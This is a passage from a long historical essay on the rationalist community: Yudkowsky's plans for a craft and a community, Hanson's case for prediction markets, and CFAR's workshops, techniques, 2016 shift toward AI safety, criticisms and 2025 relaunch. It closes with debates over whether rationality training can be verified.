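Yudkowsky's essay *Church vs. Taskforce* comes closest to treating community as a goal. He guessed that if religion disappeared, people would miss their fellow churchgoers more than the doctrine. He suspected that many half-believers stay for their friends and neighbours. He admitted that he didn't understand church life well, and that the first benefits he could think of were brownies and babysitting.

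Churches officially exist for worship, so he thought someone who set out to build a community could build a better one. Several groups could share one building, with a big video screen in place of stained glass. The groups could help members find partners, and could compete to welcome people who had just moved to town, since that is when people most need friends. He wanted to find out by experiment which of these ideas worked.

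He then asked whether a community could exist with no purpose beyond itself, and answered "Maybe you can." But he preferred what he called taskforces, groups that formed around useful work. A city with 50 Linux programmers would have a Linux group. A smaller city might have a group of 15 people who worked on open-source software of any kind, or of 15 rationalists trying to improve the world in different ways. In this plan, people would organise around rationality when there were too few of them to organise around anything more specific.

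His readers offered working examples of secular churches. One suggested the gym, and another suggested the light opera societies of British towns, whose members follow a leader's instructions exactly and turn up every week. A third, who helped run club nights to raise money for a community building, said such projects succeeded because they accepted everyone, including people with strange beliefs who would find LessWrong boring within two minutes. This reader thought a group that took only rationalists would fail, but also that a group could lose its character by growing too fast. This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's plan, because a church has to admit people who don't meet the standards a craft needs.

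### How the craft depended on the community

The comparison of two summer programmes shows why Yudkowsky needed both a craft and a community. Somebody would have to recruit the students, pay the teachers, keep them to the two versions of the course, and trace everyone five years later. No one could do all this alone, and a group could not do it if its members withheld their help over minor objections, such as Yudkowsky's example of a website's font.

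A single author couldn't supply all the content either. In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, Yudkowsky told readers not to get all their rationality from one person, and said he knew of cults that had grown that way but no true science. He had developed his own skills while working on AI, so he expected other people to develop different ones by working on other hard problems and then report back.

He also thought that reasoning well in a group might be a separate skill. One of his examples was chicken breeding. A farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs can end up with bullies that lay well at the expense of their neighbours. Breeders got much better results by selecting whole groups of hens. Similarly, training rationalists one by one might not produce people who are effective together.

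So the series mostly treats the craft as the aim and the community as the means, with friendship a benefit worth planning for. It doesn't settle where AI comes in, because of the ban. But an AI institute's failed fundraising appeal prompted Yudkowsky to take up the subject of cooperation, which suggests that he wanted a community that could get things done partly because his own cause needed one. He said that every community he had tried to build before had decayed as soon as he gave it less attention, and he hoped LessWrong's voting system would prevent this.

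The craft and the community also made conflicting demands. Students who test a school's methods honestly will sometimes have to report that the methods failed, and a group that is practising agreement won't welcome that. Yudkowsky tried to address part of this conflict in *Mandatory Secret Identities*, arguing that students should prove themselves in an outside occupation rather than aim mainly to found their own schools. Readers disliked the essay, and at the end of the series he tried again, suggesting "leave the house" as a better slogan.

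### What Yudkowsky thought was missing

Yudkowsky was uneasy about the series before it ended. In *The Craft and the Community*, he summarised a late post, *Less Meta*, as an admission that he had pushed readers towards discussing the discussion itself, and that describing how good the art might become had made what they already had look poor. He decided to return to practical advice and limited how many posts about the site itself he would promote to its front page.

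*Go Forth and Create the Art!* lists what Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality had left out. The two gaps he felt most were in coordinating groups and in overcoming akrasia, the failure to do what one has decided to do. He had written more about true beliefs than about effective action. Training, teaching and verification were also missing, as was an experimental science to base them on. He thought most people go wrong at the very start when they theorise about thinking, and he hoped his writing would prevent that. He left the rest to his readers because he had "certain other things" to do.

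Some readers doubted they were the right people for the job. One commenter said that most of them were programmers looking for something to read when they should have been working, and warned that LessWrong could become "rationalist-porn for daydreamers". The commenter proposed that each reader privately choose a failing, set a short deadline for fixing it, and post the result whether or not they succeeded. Another suggested announcing the attempts in advance, as medical researchers register their trials, because people who failed would otherwise stay quiet. A third replied that a site that was 95% entertainment and 5% effective would still be worth having.

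### Hanson's alternative

Hanson thought the project put too much weight on individuals. While the series was still running, he answered its martial arts comparison in *Rational Me or We?*. He argued that most people stay safe by living in peaceful neighbourhoods and paying someone else to learn to fight. Similarly, he thought people who want true beliefs would do better to design institutions that reward accuracy than to train each person to resist every bias.

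His example was a subsidised prediction market. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Someone with good reason to think the chance is 80% expects to make 20 cents on each contract she buys, and her purchases push the price towards her estimate. A sponsor puts up the subsidy for informed traders to win, so that people will study questions they would otherwise ignore. One specialist can then look for overconfidence wherever it appears and bet against it, while everybody else relies on the price.

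Hanson had held a version of this view for years. In *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, Hanson (2001) noted that the usual argument for being rational is that outsiders can exploit inconsistent people. The same argument applies to any group that doesn't behave like a single rational mind, yet hardly anyone worries about inconsistent groups. He suspected people care more about individual rationality because it shows off mental ability.

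In 2009 he allowed one exception. Training like a martial artist might make sense for "isolated survivalist Einsteins" who had to stop a "coming robot rampage" single-handed. That was plainly a dig at Yudkowsky, but AI risk and individual training are connected. If only a few people can see a danger, they can't rely on the consensus, and each of them has to reason well alone.

Readers raised several objections:

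- If doctors hold a false belief about medicine and a new institution shows that they are wrong, they may honestly conclude that the institution is biased. They would need some training to accept its answers.
- An institution that needs a million supporters has to win over about one person in 6,000 worldwide. One commenter doubted that even people at that level of rationality would support the ideal institution, and thought it better to start with small groups or train people further.
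- A market made up of narrow specialists might never produce an idea that combines several fields. The reader who said this gave Friendly AI as the example.

The last objection is the best, because a market can only price questions that somebody has thought to ask. On the other side, one reader observed that courts can reach the truth even though each lawyer argues only for a client. *Individual Rationality Is a Matter of Life and Death*, a longer reply on LessWrong, accepted that better institutions would be valuable but called them a speculative, long-term goal. People have to make most of their life-shaping decisions themselves, including which expert to trust.

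Hanson's method has one great advantage over a dojo, in that a market's payouts show whose predictions were right. But it works badly for the danger the institute cared about most. A contract on human extinction can't pay the people who were right, so nobody has a financial reason to buy it. Traders can still bet on earlier signs, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date, if they agree in advance how to judge the result.

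### What grew

The movement grew its community faster than its craft. Readers of Overcoming Bias were meeting in several cities before LessWrong existed. In March 2011 a member of the New York group posted *Less Wrong NYC: Case Study of a Successful Rationalist Chapter*, which linked to *Church vs. Taskforce* and *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, so at least one group had Yudkowsky's plans in mind. Some groups lasted a long time. One for readers of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten held its 195th meeting in July 2022, on rationalism and community.

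Some members moved into shared houses, especially in and around Berkeley, and Scott Alexander lived in a cluster of rationalist homes. The movement also acquired rituals. In 2011 Raymond Arnold, a member of the New York group who later worked on LessWrong, started the Secular Solstice in New York, a midwinter evening of songs and speeches that groups elsewhere adopted. Yudkowsky had warned against copying religion, but he had also said that a good hymn for atheists is just a song about something worth singing about.

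Lighthaven, the Berkeley conference campus, is the nearest thing to the shared building he had imagined. A group there has read through the Sequences together. It met 25 times in the 28 weeks after its 13th meeting in December 2024, and reached *Church vs. Taskforce* in June 2025.

Most of this looks more like a church than a taskforce. Organisations with paid staff, such as CFAR and the effective altruism charities, took on most of the work that Yudkowsky wanted communities to form around, while the meetups and houses gave people friends who cared about the same things.

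### What kind of group it became

By 2016 Alexander was often asked what rationalists believed, and he had no satisfactory answer. Many people who care about being rational don't belong to the group, and neither do plenty of statisticians who use Bayes' theorem. In *The Ideology Is Not The Movement* (2016), he argued that rationalists were a tribe, as fans, nations and religious sects are, and that it was a mistake to look for a shared belief.

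His model of how tribes form has four stages. It starts with people who already resemble each other in ways they may not be able to describe. A "rallying flag", which can be a belief, event or activity, then brings them together. They develop their own jokes, heroes, villains and history. Finally, the tribe may dissolve into the people around it. He suggested, for example, that atheists are often sceptical, sarcastic and well educated before they stop believing in God, and that atheism gives them a reason to meet.

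Alexander's main illustration was an experiment at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma. Researchers divided 22 similar boys into two camps, and the groups began insulting each other almost as soon as they met. They soon had names, flags and opposite views on swearing. Alexander thought it would be silly to blame the feud on their disagreement about swearing, since that came after the split.

Alexander joked that rationalists were people who believed Yudkowsky was the rightful caliph, then applied the model to them. Many were programmers or mathematicians with similar habits of thought, and the Sequences were the flag. He didn't mean this as an insult. He had once considered tribalism stupid but had found that friendship came more easily inside a group, and the rationalists were his best example.

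His account explains how the community could thrive while the craft made slow progress, because people who came for the Sequences could stay for each other. It also fits Anna Salamon's recollection in 2025 that the commenters and meetups of 2007 to 2011 were not yet a school of thought, which suggests that people gathered before they had much of a common doctrine. But Alexander's word "tribe" covers both a shared culture and a social circle. Someone may belong to only one of these, like a personal reader of the Sequences in a small town who knows no other rationalists, or a rationalist's housemate who knows everybody but has never read a word. The Robbers Cave boys show that a group can form around nothing, but not that this group did. A commitment to correcting one's own errors probably attracts different people from an interest in football, and gives them different grounds for criticising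 each other.

In *What exactly is the "Rationality Community?"* (2017), Arnold distinguished the "rationalsphere" from the community. The rationalsphere is a loose collection of people who talk to each other fairly regularly, some of whom don't call themselves rationalists or care much about rationality. The community is the smaller set of people within it who want friends, colleagues and perhaps partners who share their interests. He found that some people in the wider group mainly want to understand the world, some want to have a large effect on it, and some want better lives for themselves and those close to them.

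These correspond roughly to the craft, the practical causes (including AI safety) and the community. Arnold thought each helped the others. A party is fun, but it also lets people exchange ideas and meet collaborators. A village can build a market even if its inhabitants disagree about religion. But he said rationalists seemed systematically bad at a set of interpersonal skills. *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* had made much the same complaint eight years earlier. Arnold called his attempt to fix the problem Project Hufflepuff, after the Hogwarts house known for loyalty and hard work.

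One commenter objected that the three motives weren't equal. The commenter said a group that worked hard and looked after its members but cared little about truth might be admirable, but would no longer feel like "our people". Arnold agreed about a group that didn't care about truth at all. But he thought many people valued truth as a means to something else, and that honest thinkers and people who got things done were both too rare for the two groups to fight over members. Months later the commenter replied that this sounded like a request for one side to stop arguing while the other kept recruiting.

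Official definitions still differ on this point. LessWrong defines its community as the people who write on the site and contribute to its mission of "refining the art of human rationality", which puts the craft first. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* describes a "social and intellectual community" with an interest in bias, Bayesian reasoning and existential risk. Someone who only comes to social events doesn't belong under the first definition but might under the second.

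Others thought the group had fallen short of Yudkowsky's 2009 plan. In November 2017, one of them published a LessWrong post titled *The Craft & The Community—A Post-Mortem & Resurrection*. In *Creating a truly formidable Art*, someone who worked at CFAR in its early days recalled repeated failures to produce any hint of the full art, and endless conversations that led nowhere.

People have kept trying on a smaller scale. *Lsusr's Rationality Dojo* (lsusr, 2024) describes a class that the LessWrong writer ran for six months after meeting an enthusiastic newcomer at a meetup. The newcomer grew up as an evangelical Christian, had recently discovered the Sequences, and was very confident that Yudkowsky was right. After a couple of questions, he realised that his beliefs had many flaws.

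## The Center for Applied Rationality and its changes of mission

CFAR was the movement's main attempt to build the school of reasoning that Yudkowsky had asked for in 2009. It ran about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020, mostly stopped for five years, and started again in November 2025. Its leaders' explanations of its purpose changed over time, and the people who paid for it often had their own reasons for doing so.

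### Inside a workshop

At a CFAR workshop, about 25 guests share a large house with a dozen or so staff and volunteers from Wednesday evening until Sunday night or Monday morning. They take classes, practise in pairs, and talk over meals and late into the evening. When CFAR announced its return in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), it explained that workshops last four and a half days because people usually need two days to get used to a group of strangers, which leaves two and a half for frank conversation.

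A place at a CFAR retreat cost $3,900 until 2020. CFAR now charges most people between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, including food and lodging. Participants can ask for a refund if, two weeks after getting home, they don't think the retreat was worth it. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first, because there is some evidence that similar retreats can trigger an episode.

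Guests list their "bugs", things in their lives that they would like to fix, and the classes offer ways of working on them. In a resolve cycle, a guest sets a timer for five minutes and tries to solve one of her bugs before it rings. In the class on the "inner simulator", she imagines that her plan has failed and notices whether she feels surprised. If she doesn't, the plan needs more work. In goal factoring, she lists what she hopes to get from an activity and looks for a better way to get each thing. CFAR applied this to its own workshops in 2025, suggesting that people who mainly wanted a break could go camping with friends and those who wanted to support the movement could start a local meetup.

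CFAR also planned for guests to make friends, keeping classes small and giving out flashcards of everyone's names and faces. Salamon (2025), in *What's going on at CFAR?*, wrote that many guests had told her they made their first new friend in the ten or more years since college at a workshop. She saw this as part of the training, because she thinks the same conversations that change how people reason also make them friends.

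### Trigger-action plans

Yudkowsky had listed the failure to do what one has decided to do as one of the biggest gaps in his own writing. CFAR's remedy was the trigger-action plan, which ties an action to something the person is going to notice anyway. Suppose someone has decided to exercise more and keeps not doing it. She would make a plan like this:

1. Choose a small, definite action. "Exercise more" is too vague, but "put on my running shoes" will do.
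2. Find a trigger that already happens when she could take the action, and that she can't miss. "In the evening" is a poor trigger because nothing marks the moment. Hanging up her coat after work is a good one.
3. Join the two: "When I hang up my coat, I put on my running shoes."
4. Rehearse it by picturing the coat hook and then the shoes, several times over, until thinking of one brings the other to mind.
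5. Check after a week. If she keeps forgetting, she needs a more noticeable trigger. If she remembers but doesn't do it, she needs an easier action.

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer had already studied plans of this form, which he called implementation intentions. They let her make the decision once, in advance, instead of every evening when she is tired. But the plan doesn't help her decide whether running is a good use of her time, and it doesn't help if part of her doesn't want to run. Goal factoring is meant for such problems.

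### Double crux

Double crux is a method for two people who disagree and both want to find out who is right. A crux for a belief is another claim that the belief depends on, so that someone who changed her mind about the claim would also change her mind about the belief. A double crux is a claim that is a crux for both people and that they disagree about.

Suppose Ann thinks her town should build a bypass and Ben thinks it shouldn't. They first state the disagreement precisely enough to be sure they have one. Then each looks for their own cruxes. Ann wants the bypass because it would take traffic out of the centre, and she would drop the idea if it didn't. Ben expects the new road to attract more cars and leave the centre as busy as before, and he would support it if he were wrong about that. Whether the bypass would reduce traffic in the centre is their double crux, so they can stop arguing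 about the bypass and look up what happened in similar towns. If that doesn't settle it, they repeat the process on the traffic question.

Probabilities show why this works. Let B be the claim that building the bypass is right, and C the claim that it would clear the centre. For each person:

P(B) = P(B | C) × P(C) + P(B | not C) × P(not C)

Suppose Ann and Ben would each be 90% confident in B if C were true and 10% confident if C were false. Ann gives C a 90% chance, so her confidence in B is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Ben gives C a 20% chance, so his is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. If the evidence from other towns brings them both to 80% on C, they will both be 74% confident in B.

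Suppose Ben also cares about a wood on the route, and would be only 30% confident in B even if the bypass cleared the centre. The same evidence then raises his confidence in B from 14% to 26%, and he still opposes the road. C was never a crux for him, though he may sincerely have thought it was. Many disagreements are like this, resting on a dozen small reasons or on different values. The method also requires people to give the reasons that actually move them, rather than the ones that sound best in an argument, which they may be used to giving.

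### The founding aims

Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes a *New York Times* account of how CFAR began. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered to work out how to overcome that. The same argument had led Yudkowsky to write essays about reasoning, which CFAR would instead teach in classes.

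The first week-long camp, in May and June 2011, was called "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk". The 2012 camps were called "Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness". The organisation registered as a charity called the Feynman Foundation in July 2011 and took its present name in 2012.

The founders had different aims. Julia Galef and Michael Smith joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation, one that would teach people to reason without steering them to a particular cause, while Salamon had AI in mind. In 2016 she admitted that she had handled this badly with both of them, and blamed a lack of planning rather than any scheme. The institute's leaders expected CFAR to help them. In an October 2013 conversation recorded in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said the institute's tactics were to hold research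 workshops and to "factor out community growth stuff to CFAR as much as possible".

CFAR ran seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015, as well as a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers. In July 2015 it also ran a three-week programme for the institute, the MIRI Summer Fellows. A year later, before CFAR changed its mission, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,035,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, was one of CFAR's biggest donors. It had doubts about CFAR's management and thought the organisation had improved little in two years, with the possible exception of the Summer Fellows programme, which it understood had been fairly good at recruiting staff for the institute. In *Center for Applied Rationality general support*, it explained that it was interested in the workshops mainly because they introduced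 people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it.

### The announcement of December 2016

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, posted on LessWrong on 3 December 2016, Salamon (2016) announced that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety. She wrote that AI safety efforts were "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" than by the number of people who endorsed them. By collective epistemology she meant how well a group can work out together what is true. Someone who repeats that AI is dangerous without knowing why can't help decide what to do about it.

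CFAR would therefore try to improve how people think, alone and together, within the small groups working on existential risk. It said it wanted AI students and researchers who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works. Salamon acknowledged that CFAR had for some time made its plans partly by working backwards from AI, so the announcement was only partly a change of direction.

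Her slogan for the approach was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". Boosting a signal means spreading an existing view, while the Brier score measures how accurate someone's probabilities are. For a forecast p, it is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Readers commenting on the announcement pointed out that a lower score is better, so the aim should be to reduce it. One reader objected more seriously that the score barely distinguishes between some forecasts that are enormously different to anybody worried about rare catastrophes. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98, and a forecast of one in a million scores almost exactly 1. The reader preferred a logarithmic score, which penalizes the second forecast far more.

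CFAR also put a new mission statement on its website, offering "high-quality training to a small number of people" whom it considered unusually well placed to help the world. In the discussion of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*, one reader asked for evidence that these people were better placed than anyone else of similar intelligence in a rich country. Others couldn't find a mission in the statement or couldn't get through its jargon. Two weeks after the announcement, Zolayvar (2016) started a thread titled *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. In that thread, Salamon offered the phrase "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and said she hadn't worked out how to express the actual idea clearly.

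### The case for staying neutral

The most worrying objection was about the methods CFAR would discover. A lawyer who worked on homelessness, and who had attended one of the 2011 camps, described an organisation whose staff think AI is the most important cause, mostly teach people who work on AI, and spend their free time with people who agree. Such staff would be strongly tempted to find, promote and discuss only ways of reasoning that support their view of AI. This could happen even if they were honest, because a technique that led students away from AI would seem to them not to work. Everyone else would then inherit techniques selected for the conclusion they led to.

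He also thought AI risk was a poor subject for testing the tools. People who work on climate change, and their critics, can look up the global temperature. Someone who has worked for ten years to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without securing a single warhead knows the work isn't going well. Nobody had a comparable measure for AI risk, so nobody could tell whether CFAR's students were getting better at reducing it.

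A defender of the new focus drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that people working on AI safety could help CFAR develop lessons on forming accurate beliefs. In this view, CFAR had struggled to develop these lessons because most people rarely need to weigh thin and conflicting evidence, while people working on AI safety had to do so all the time. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that people learn to think by working on hard problems. Both arguments seem only partly right to me, and they are hard to reconcile, because a problem with little feedback gives people plenty of practice in judgement but doesn't show them whether the practice has helped.

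Several readers worried that the change would keep people away. One supported rationality as a project but doubted much of the institute's work. This reader had enjoyed a CFAR workshop that May, and had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from the institute, or at least pretended to be. Some people who considered AI safety extremely important argued that a neutral CFAR would serve the cause better, because it could bring in people whom an open focus on AI would put off. Another supporter feared that students would feel more pressure to accept the community's view of AI without thinking it through. At least two donors said they would stop giving.

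The lawyer did not object to workshops for AI researchers, but he asked what CFAR would gain by devoting all of its effort to AI safety instead of about half. The best reply he got was that people can make bolder plans together when everyone in the room is committed to AI safety and knows that the others are too, which an organisation that presents itself as neutral can't offer. This helps a group get things done, but it also makes it harder for the group to discover that its shared view is wrong.

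### Salamon's answers

Salamon replied on 12 December that CFAR could keep some parts of neutrality but not others. She said staff would give students all the information the students would want, including information the staff thought misleading. They would introduce students to skilled thinkers, whatever those thinkers believed, and let the students' own values and arguments develop. They would avoid any method that would work less well if the students knew how it worked. But CFAR would not try to promote every use of rationality equally, because it was too small to do so.

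In the comments she added that the general workshops would continue, with about as much development work as before. Her reasons were that an independent community of varied people improves the art and keeps it honest, and that CFAR still needed the fees. When a reader proposed two organisations, one for rationality in general and one for AI, she guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff for both. But Galef would start a small project, which would take no position on AI, to run double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia. Galef stepped down as president at the end of the year, and Salamon took over.

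These promises address the fear that CFAR would push its students towards AI well. They do less to address the lawyer's main worry, because a teacher can answer every question honestly and still have spent the previous year developing only the techniques her colleagues liked. The lawyer didn't expect double crux or anything else to settle the dispute. He thought the two sides disagreed because he was a lawyer and they were mathematicians and engineers.

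### From 2017 to the pause

CFAR held eight main workshops in 2017 and a separate one for the institute's researchers. By that July it had 909 workshop alumni, according to its website. In February 2018 it and the institute began running workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which mixed material like CFAR's own with sessions on forecasting AI and on where the technical problems lie. The two ran eight of these in 2018 and many more in 2019. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2018 with another $1,000,000 over two years, again citing links to effective altruism as its main reason.

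In September 2018 CFAR dissolved the volunteer council that handled disputes among its alumni, because the council had made poor decisions about allegations of sexual harassment and manipulation against a member of the community. It held no fundraiser that year, which left it short of money in 2019. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy made a final grant of $375,000, enough for about a year. Open Philanthropy's grants in Rice and Naik's timeline total about $3.6 million, including money for the teenagers' camps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $1.6 million by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*.

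The pandemic stopped CFAR's workshops a few weeks after the last Open Philanthropy grant. CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, but did not resume its regular programme until 2025.

### Salamon's account of the money and the guests

In December 2025 Salamon published a long fundraising appeal in which she acknowledged that a large majority of donations to CFAR from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI. These donors gave because CFAR recruited for the institute and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety work, or because they expected CFAR to help in some other way. Much of the fee income came from effective altruists who had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good, and so minded the $3,900 fee less.

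She gave no figures for the donors. Open Philanthropy's stated reason was effective altruism in general, but the funder and the movement both cared about AI, so the two accounts are compatible. Her description of her own motives is stronger evidence, since she was there and it does her little credit. She was afraid of AI all the time. At workshops she tried to put that aside and take an interest in the guests, but she was also there to make progress on AI. She gave priority to guests with the mathematics or programming skills for AI safety, especially if they thought the way the institute did. After them came people likely to donate, organise other alumni or spread the culture. She was too tired to care much about someone who could make things that CFAR's staff couldn't.

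CFAR counts about 1,900 guests at programmes of four and a half days or longer. The figure includes repeat visits, so the number of individuals is lower. The average across sixty retreats is about 32 guests, which matches the usual workshop size that CFAR gave on its website.

Salamon's account covers the whole period from 2012, so the narrowing that critics feared in 2016 had begun well before the announcement made it official. She also conceded that she used to withhold information about how CFAR worked so that people couldn't criticise its plans, and that she feared public doubts because she thought her staff would lose heart. Her main complaint about the old workshops was that she and many of her colleagues did not always try as hard to listen to guests as to influence them.

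Not everyone who taught at CFAR was thinking about AI. Leah, who taught there for a year in its early days, replied that some colleagues clearly saw the job as their best contribution to reducing existential risk. She did not, and she said that goal had much less influence on how she saw the classes or the guests. She used to tell people she taught "defensive driving for your brain". She counted a guest as a success if they became more comfortable with uncertainty, or more willing to take a one-in-ten chance several times when there was little to lose, instead of giving up after the first failure. Salamon's description of how guests were valued therefore applies to the leadership and some of the staff.

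### Duncan Sabien's warning

Duncan Sabien, who was CFAR's curriculum director for much of his time there and wrote its handbook, left in 2019. When CFAR announced its return, he wrote in the comments that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending its workshops. Participants spend days away from home, questioning their goals and habits with instructors who have higher status than they do. Sabien thought this made them vulnerable, and he did not trust some of the staff to look after them.

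He said he had seen that certain colleagues had other aims, often unstated, and might rank guests' interests second, third or lower. He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95% of participants. That is a loose estimate, but 5% of 1,900 attendances would still be 95. He expected someone to answer that the staff had admitted the fault and changed, but said he would give little weight to such assurances from people who had fixed earlier failings and then failed in several new ways.

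Sabien did not describe specific incidents, and one reader objected that this left CFAR with nothing it could answer. Another said that the earlier workshops had often helped people, including him, but that group pressure had also fairly often damaged people's thinking. Salamon supports part of Sabien's charge, since she admits that staff had purposes for their guests that the guests did not share. She and Sabien disagree about whether the same people can now do better. Salamon mentioned his criticism in her appeal so that donors would know about it.

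### The relaunch

The new organisation asks people to call it "a Center for Applied Rationality", to avoid claiming to be the only one. Salamon is its executive director. The instructors all work very part-time, partly because full-time work there had been hard on their predecessors, and partly so that nobody's livelihood depends on keeping CFAR open.

About two thirds of the classes are old ones. The rest encourage guests to use techniques without treating themselves as machines to adjust. One suggests that guests log the times their own behaviour surprises them. Others take the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that an economy combines knowledge no single planner has, and apply it to the parts of a mind. CFAR used to define success partly as reaching the goals a person states. Salamon has kept the aim of forming true beliefs, but she now prefers to work with what gives people pride and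 energy, because she thinks the old standard could lead people to burn out pursuing goals they had only put into words.

At the workshop of 5 to 9 November 2025, guests spent three and a half hours on an exercise called Questing. They took turns as "hero" and "sidekick" for about ten minutes at a time. The hero worked on anything she liked, and the sidekick helped as she directed. Guests rated Questing higher than any other activity, whereas similar exercises had left earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked. Salamon took this difference as a sign that the staff had stopped trying to do things to people. Jack Carroll, another instructor, had told her that he used to feel "at war" with participants. He later said that he had exaggerated, and that he had stopped feeling he had to sell them something. These accounts come from the staff and one exit survey, taken while guests were still at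 the workshop.

Salamon says that CFAR no longer plans backwards from AI. It does not aim to recruit people to AI safety or to change AI policy, and it asks guests to keep using a technique only if they can see that it is doing them good. She wrote that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety". CFAR has also stopped trying to raise the general standard of reasoning in society. One donor thought the new plans overlooked the use of AI in reasoning. He argued that from 2026, reasoning well would mean using AI systems for tasks such as making rough estimates and mediating a double crux, and that a school of rationality ought to teach this.

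Giving up the old purpose also meant giving up the old reasons to donate. CFAR had hoped that its new fees would roughly cover its costs, but the November workshop lost about $28,400. Salamon's plan for 2026 included four main workshops, beginning near Austin, Texas, on 21 January, and these net costs:

| Item | Expected net cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| The venue in Bodega Bay, California | $20,000 to $50,000 |
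| Four workshops | $130,600 |
| Developing classes | $25,000 |
| Total | $247,600 to $277,600 |

CFAR had about $129,000 and needed another $119,000 to $149,000. It set a basic target of $125,000 in donations and a higher one of $200,000. If nobody gave, it could sell the venue and operate on the proceeds for a few years. Salamon wrote that if CFAR couldn't support itself under its new principles, she would close it rather than return to the old ones.

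## Does training make people more rational?

CFAR's refund offer tests whether guests are satisfied, but a guest can be very satisfied with a course that hasn't changed how she thinks. Yudkowsky had asked for a harder test in March 2009, before there were any workshops. He thought the usefulness of the movement's ideas about reasoning would depend overwhelmingly on how well people could check them. Years later, *Rationality Verification*, by Yudkowsky and Ravid, still described this checking as possibly the largest problem for anyone who wants to train rationality.

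### Duels, surveys and hedge funds

In *3 Levels of Rationality Verification*, Yudkowsky sorted tests by what people can do with the results. A reputational test shows that a teacher isn't a fraud. For example, a martial arts master who fights realistic duels against other schools and doesn't lose too often has earned some trust, but the duels don't show which of his lessons are effective.

Finding out whether training makes people more rational takes an experiment. A researcher randomly assigns 100 students to one teaching method and 100 to another, then measures them all. The measure can be crude. Asking someone how good she feels on a scale of 1 to 10 reveals little about her, but the errors mostly cancel out across 100 people, and psychologists built a field of research on such questions.

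An organisational test has to be good enough to decide who gets a job or a degree, even though candidates will try to cheat. An employer who hired people for being happy couldn't just ask applicants whether they were happy, because they would have a reason to lie. Yudkowsky's other example was a hedge fund that reports returns of 20%. Its managers may be skilled, or they may be selling other investors insurance against a crash, which brings in steady income until one happens.

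He asked readers for ideas, including stupid ones. One suggested that respected members slip deliberate errors into their posts for others to catch. Another proposed a scoring rule, with one point for reporting a real error and minus nine for a false alarm. A reader who thinks an error is real with probability p gains p − 9(1 − p) points on average by reporting it, so she should report it only if p is above 90%. A third objected to the scheme because people on LessWrong say controversial things, and a reader might find a genuine mistake that the writer refuses to admit. Someone else objected that people who know they are being tested will show how rational they can be when they try, which may be very different from how they usually behave.

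*Schools Proliferating Without Evidence*, which Yudkowsky published the same day, warns about doing without tests. It draws on *House of Cards*, a book about psychotherapy by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Patients who saw a therapist recovered faster than people who did nothing. But no school of therapy did detectably better than another, experienced therapists did no better than new ones, and patients benefited as much from talking to a randomly chosen professor of another subject. Because no experiments settled which methods worked, therapists gained prestige by founding their own schools. Yudkowsky acknowledged that things might have improved since Dawes wrote, and said he had heard of good evidence for cognitive behavioural therapy.

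### Alexander's guess of 0.1

Less than a month later, Scott Alexander argued in *Extreme Rationality* that the movement expected far too much from what he called x-rationality. The term covered whatever people learn from Overcoming Bias and LessWrong beyond the ordinary good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He had gained a lot of mental clarity from it, but almost no practical benefits he could think of. Vladimir Nesov had recently asked readers to list their own practical benefits, and only a handful replied. Anna Salamon, one of the few with an impressive list, was surprised not to see more, since she thought the placebo effect alone should have produced them.

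Alexander guessed that the correlation between x-rationality and success in life was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in a field like finance. A correlation of 0.1 would account for 1% of the variation in success. Someone better at x-rationality than 84% of people could then expect to be more successful than about 54% of them.

He had several reasons. More rationality won't help people who lack the willpower to carry out their decisions, which he compared to adding more of one ingredient to a chemical reaction that has run out of another. He also thought most people already reason well about practical matters, whatever they believe about politics or religion. A pool player doesn't solve equations before each shot, and would probably play worse if he tried. Finally, success depends on so many other things, including height and hairstyle, that a modest benefit from rationality would be hard to see.

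He proposed that readers check by counting their conscious decisions for a week or a month, noting how many they made with x-rationality and whether they then did what they had decided. In his own first few days, he rarely used x-rationality, and when he did, he often ignored the conclusion.

The first reply listed ordinary mistakes that training should fix. People spend years preparing for a career without looking up what it pays or how many applicants get in. They tailgate other drivers but won't swim in Florida because of sharks. Yudkowsky answered that any everyday benefit of his techniques was a by-product of his work on AI.

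Alexander shifted his view slightly after readers pointed out that evidence-based medicine is formal rationality applied to a job. He came to think that a good course in statistics and common biases might improve performance by 10% to 20% in some fields, with most of the benefit coming from the first year of training. Neither side had much data. Alexander had one forum thread, a few days of tally marks and a lack of famous examples. His critics had a list of errors, but nobody had yet shown that people could be taught to avoid them.

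### Thirty-two applicants

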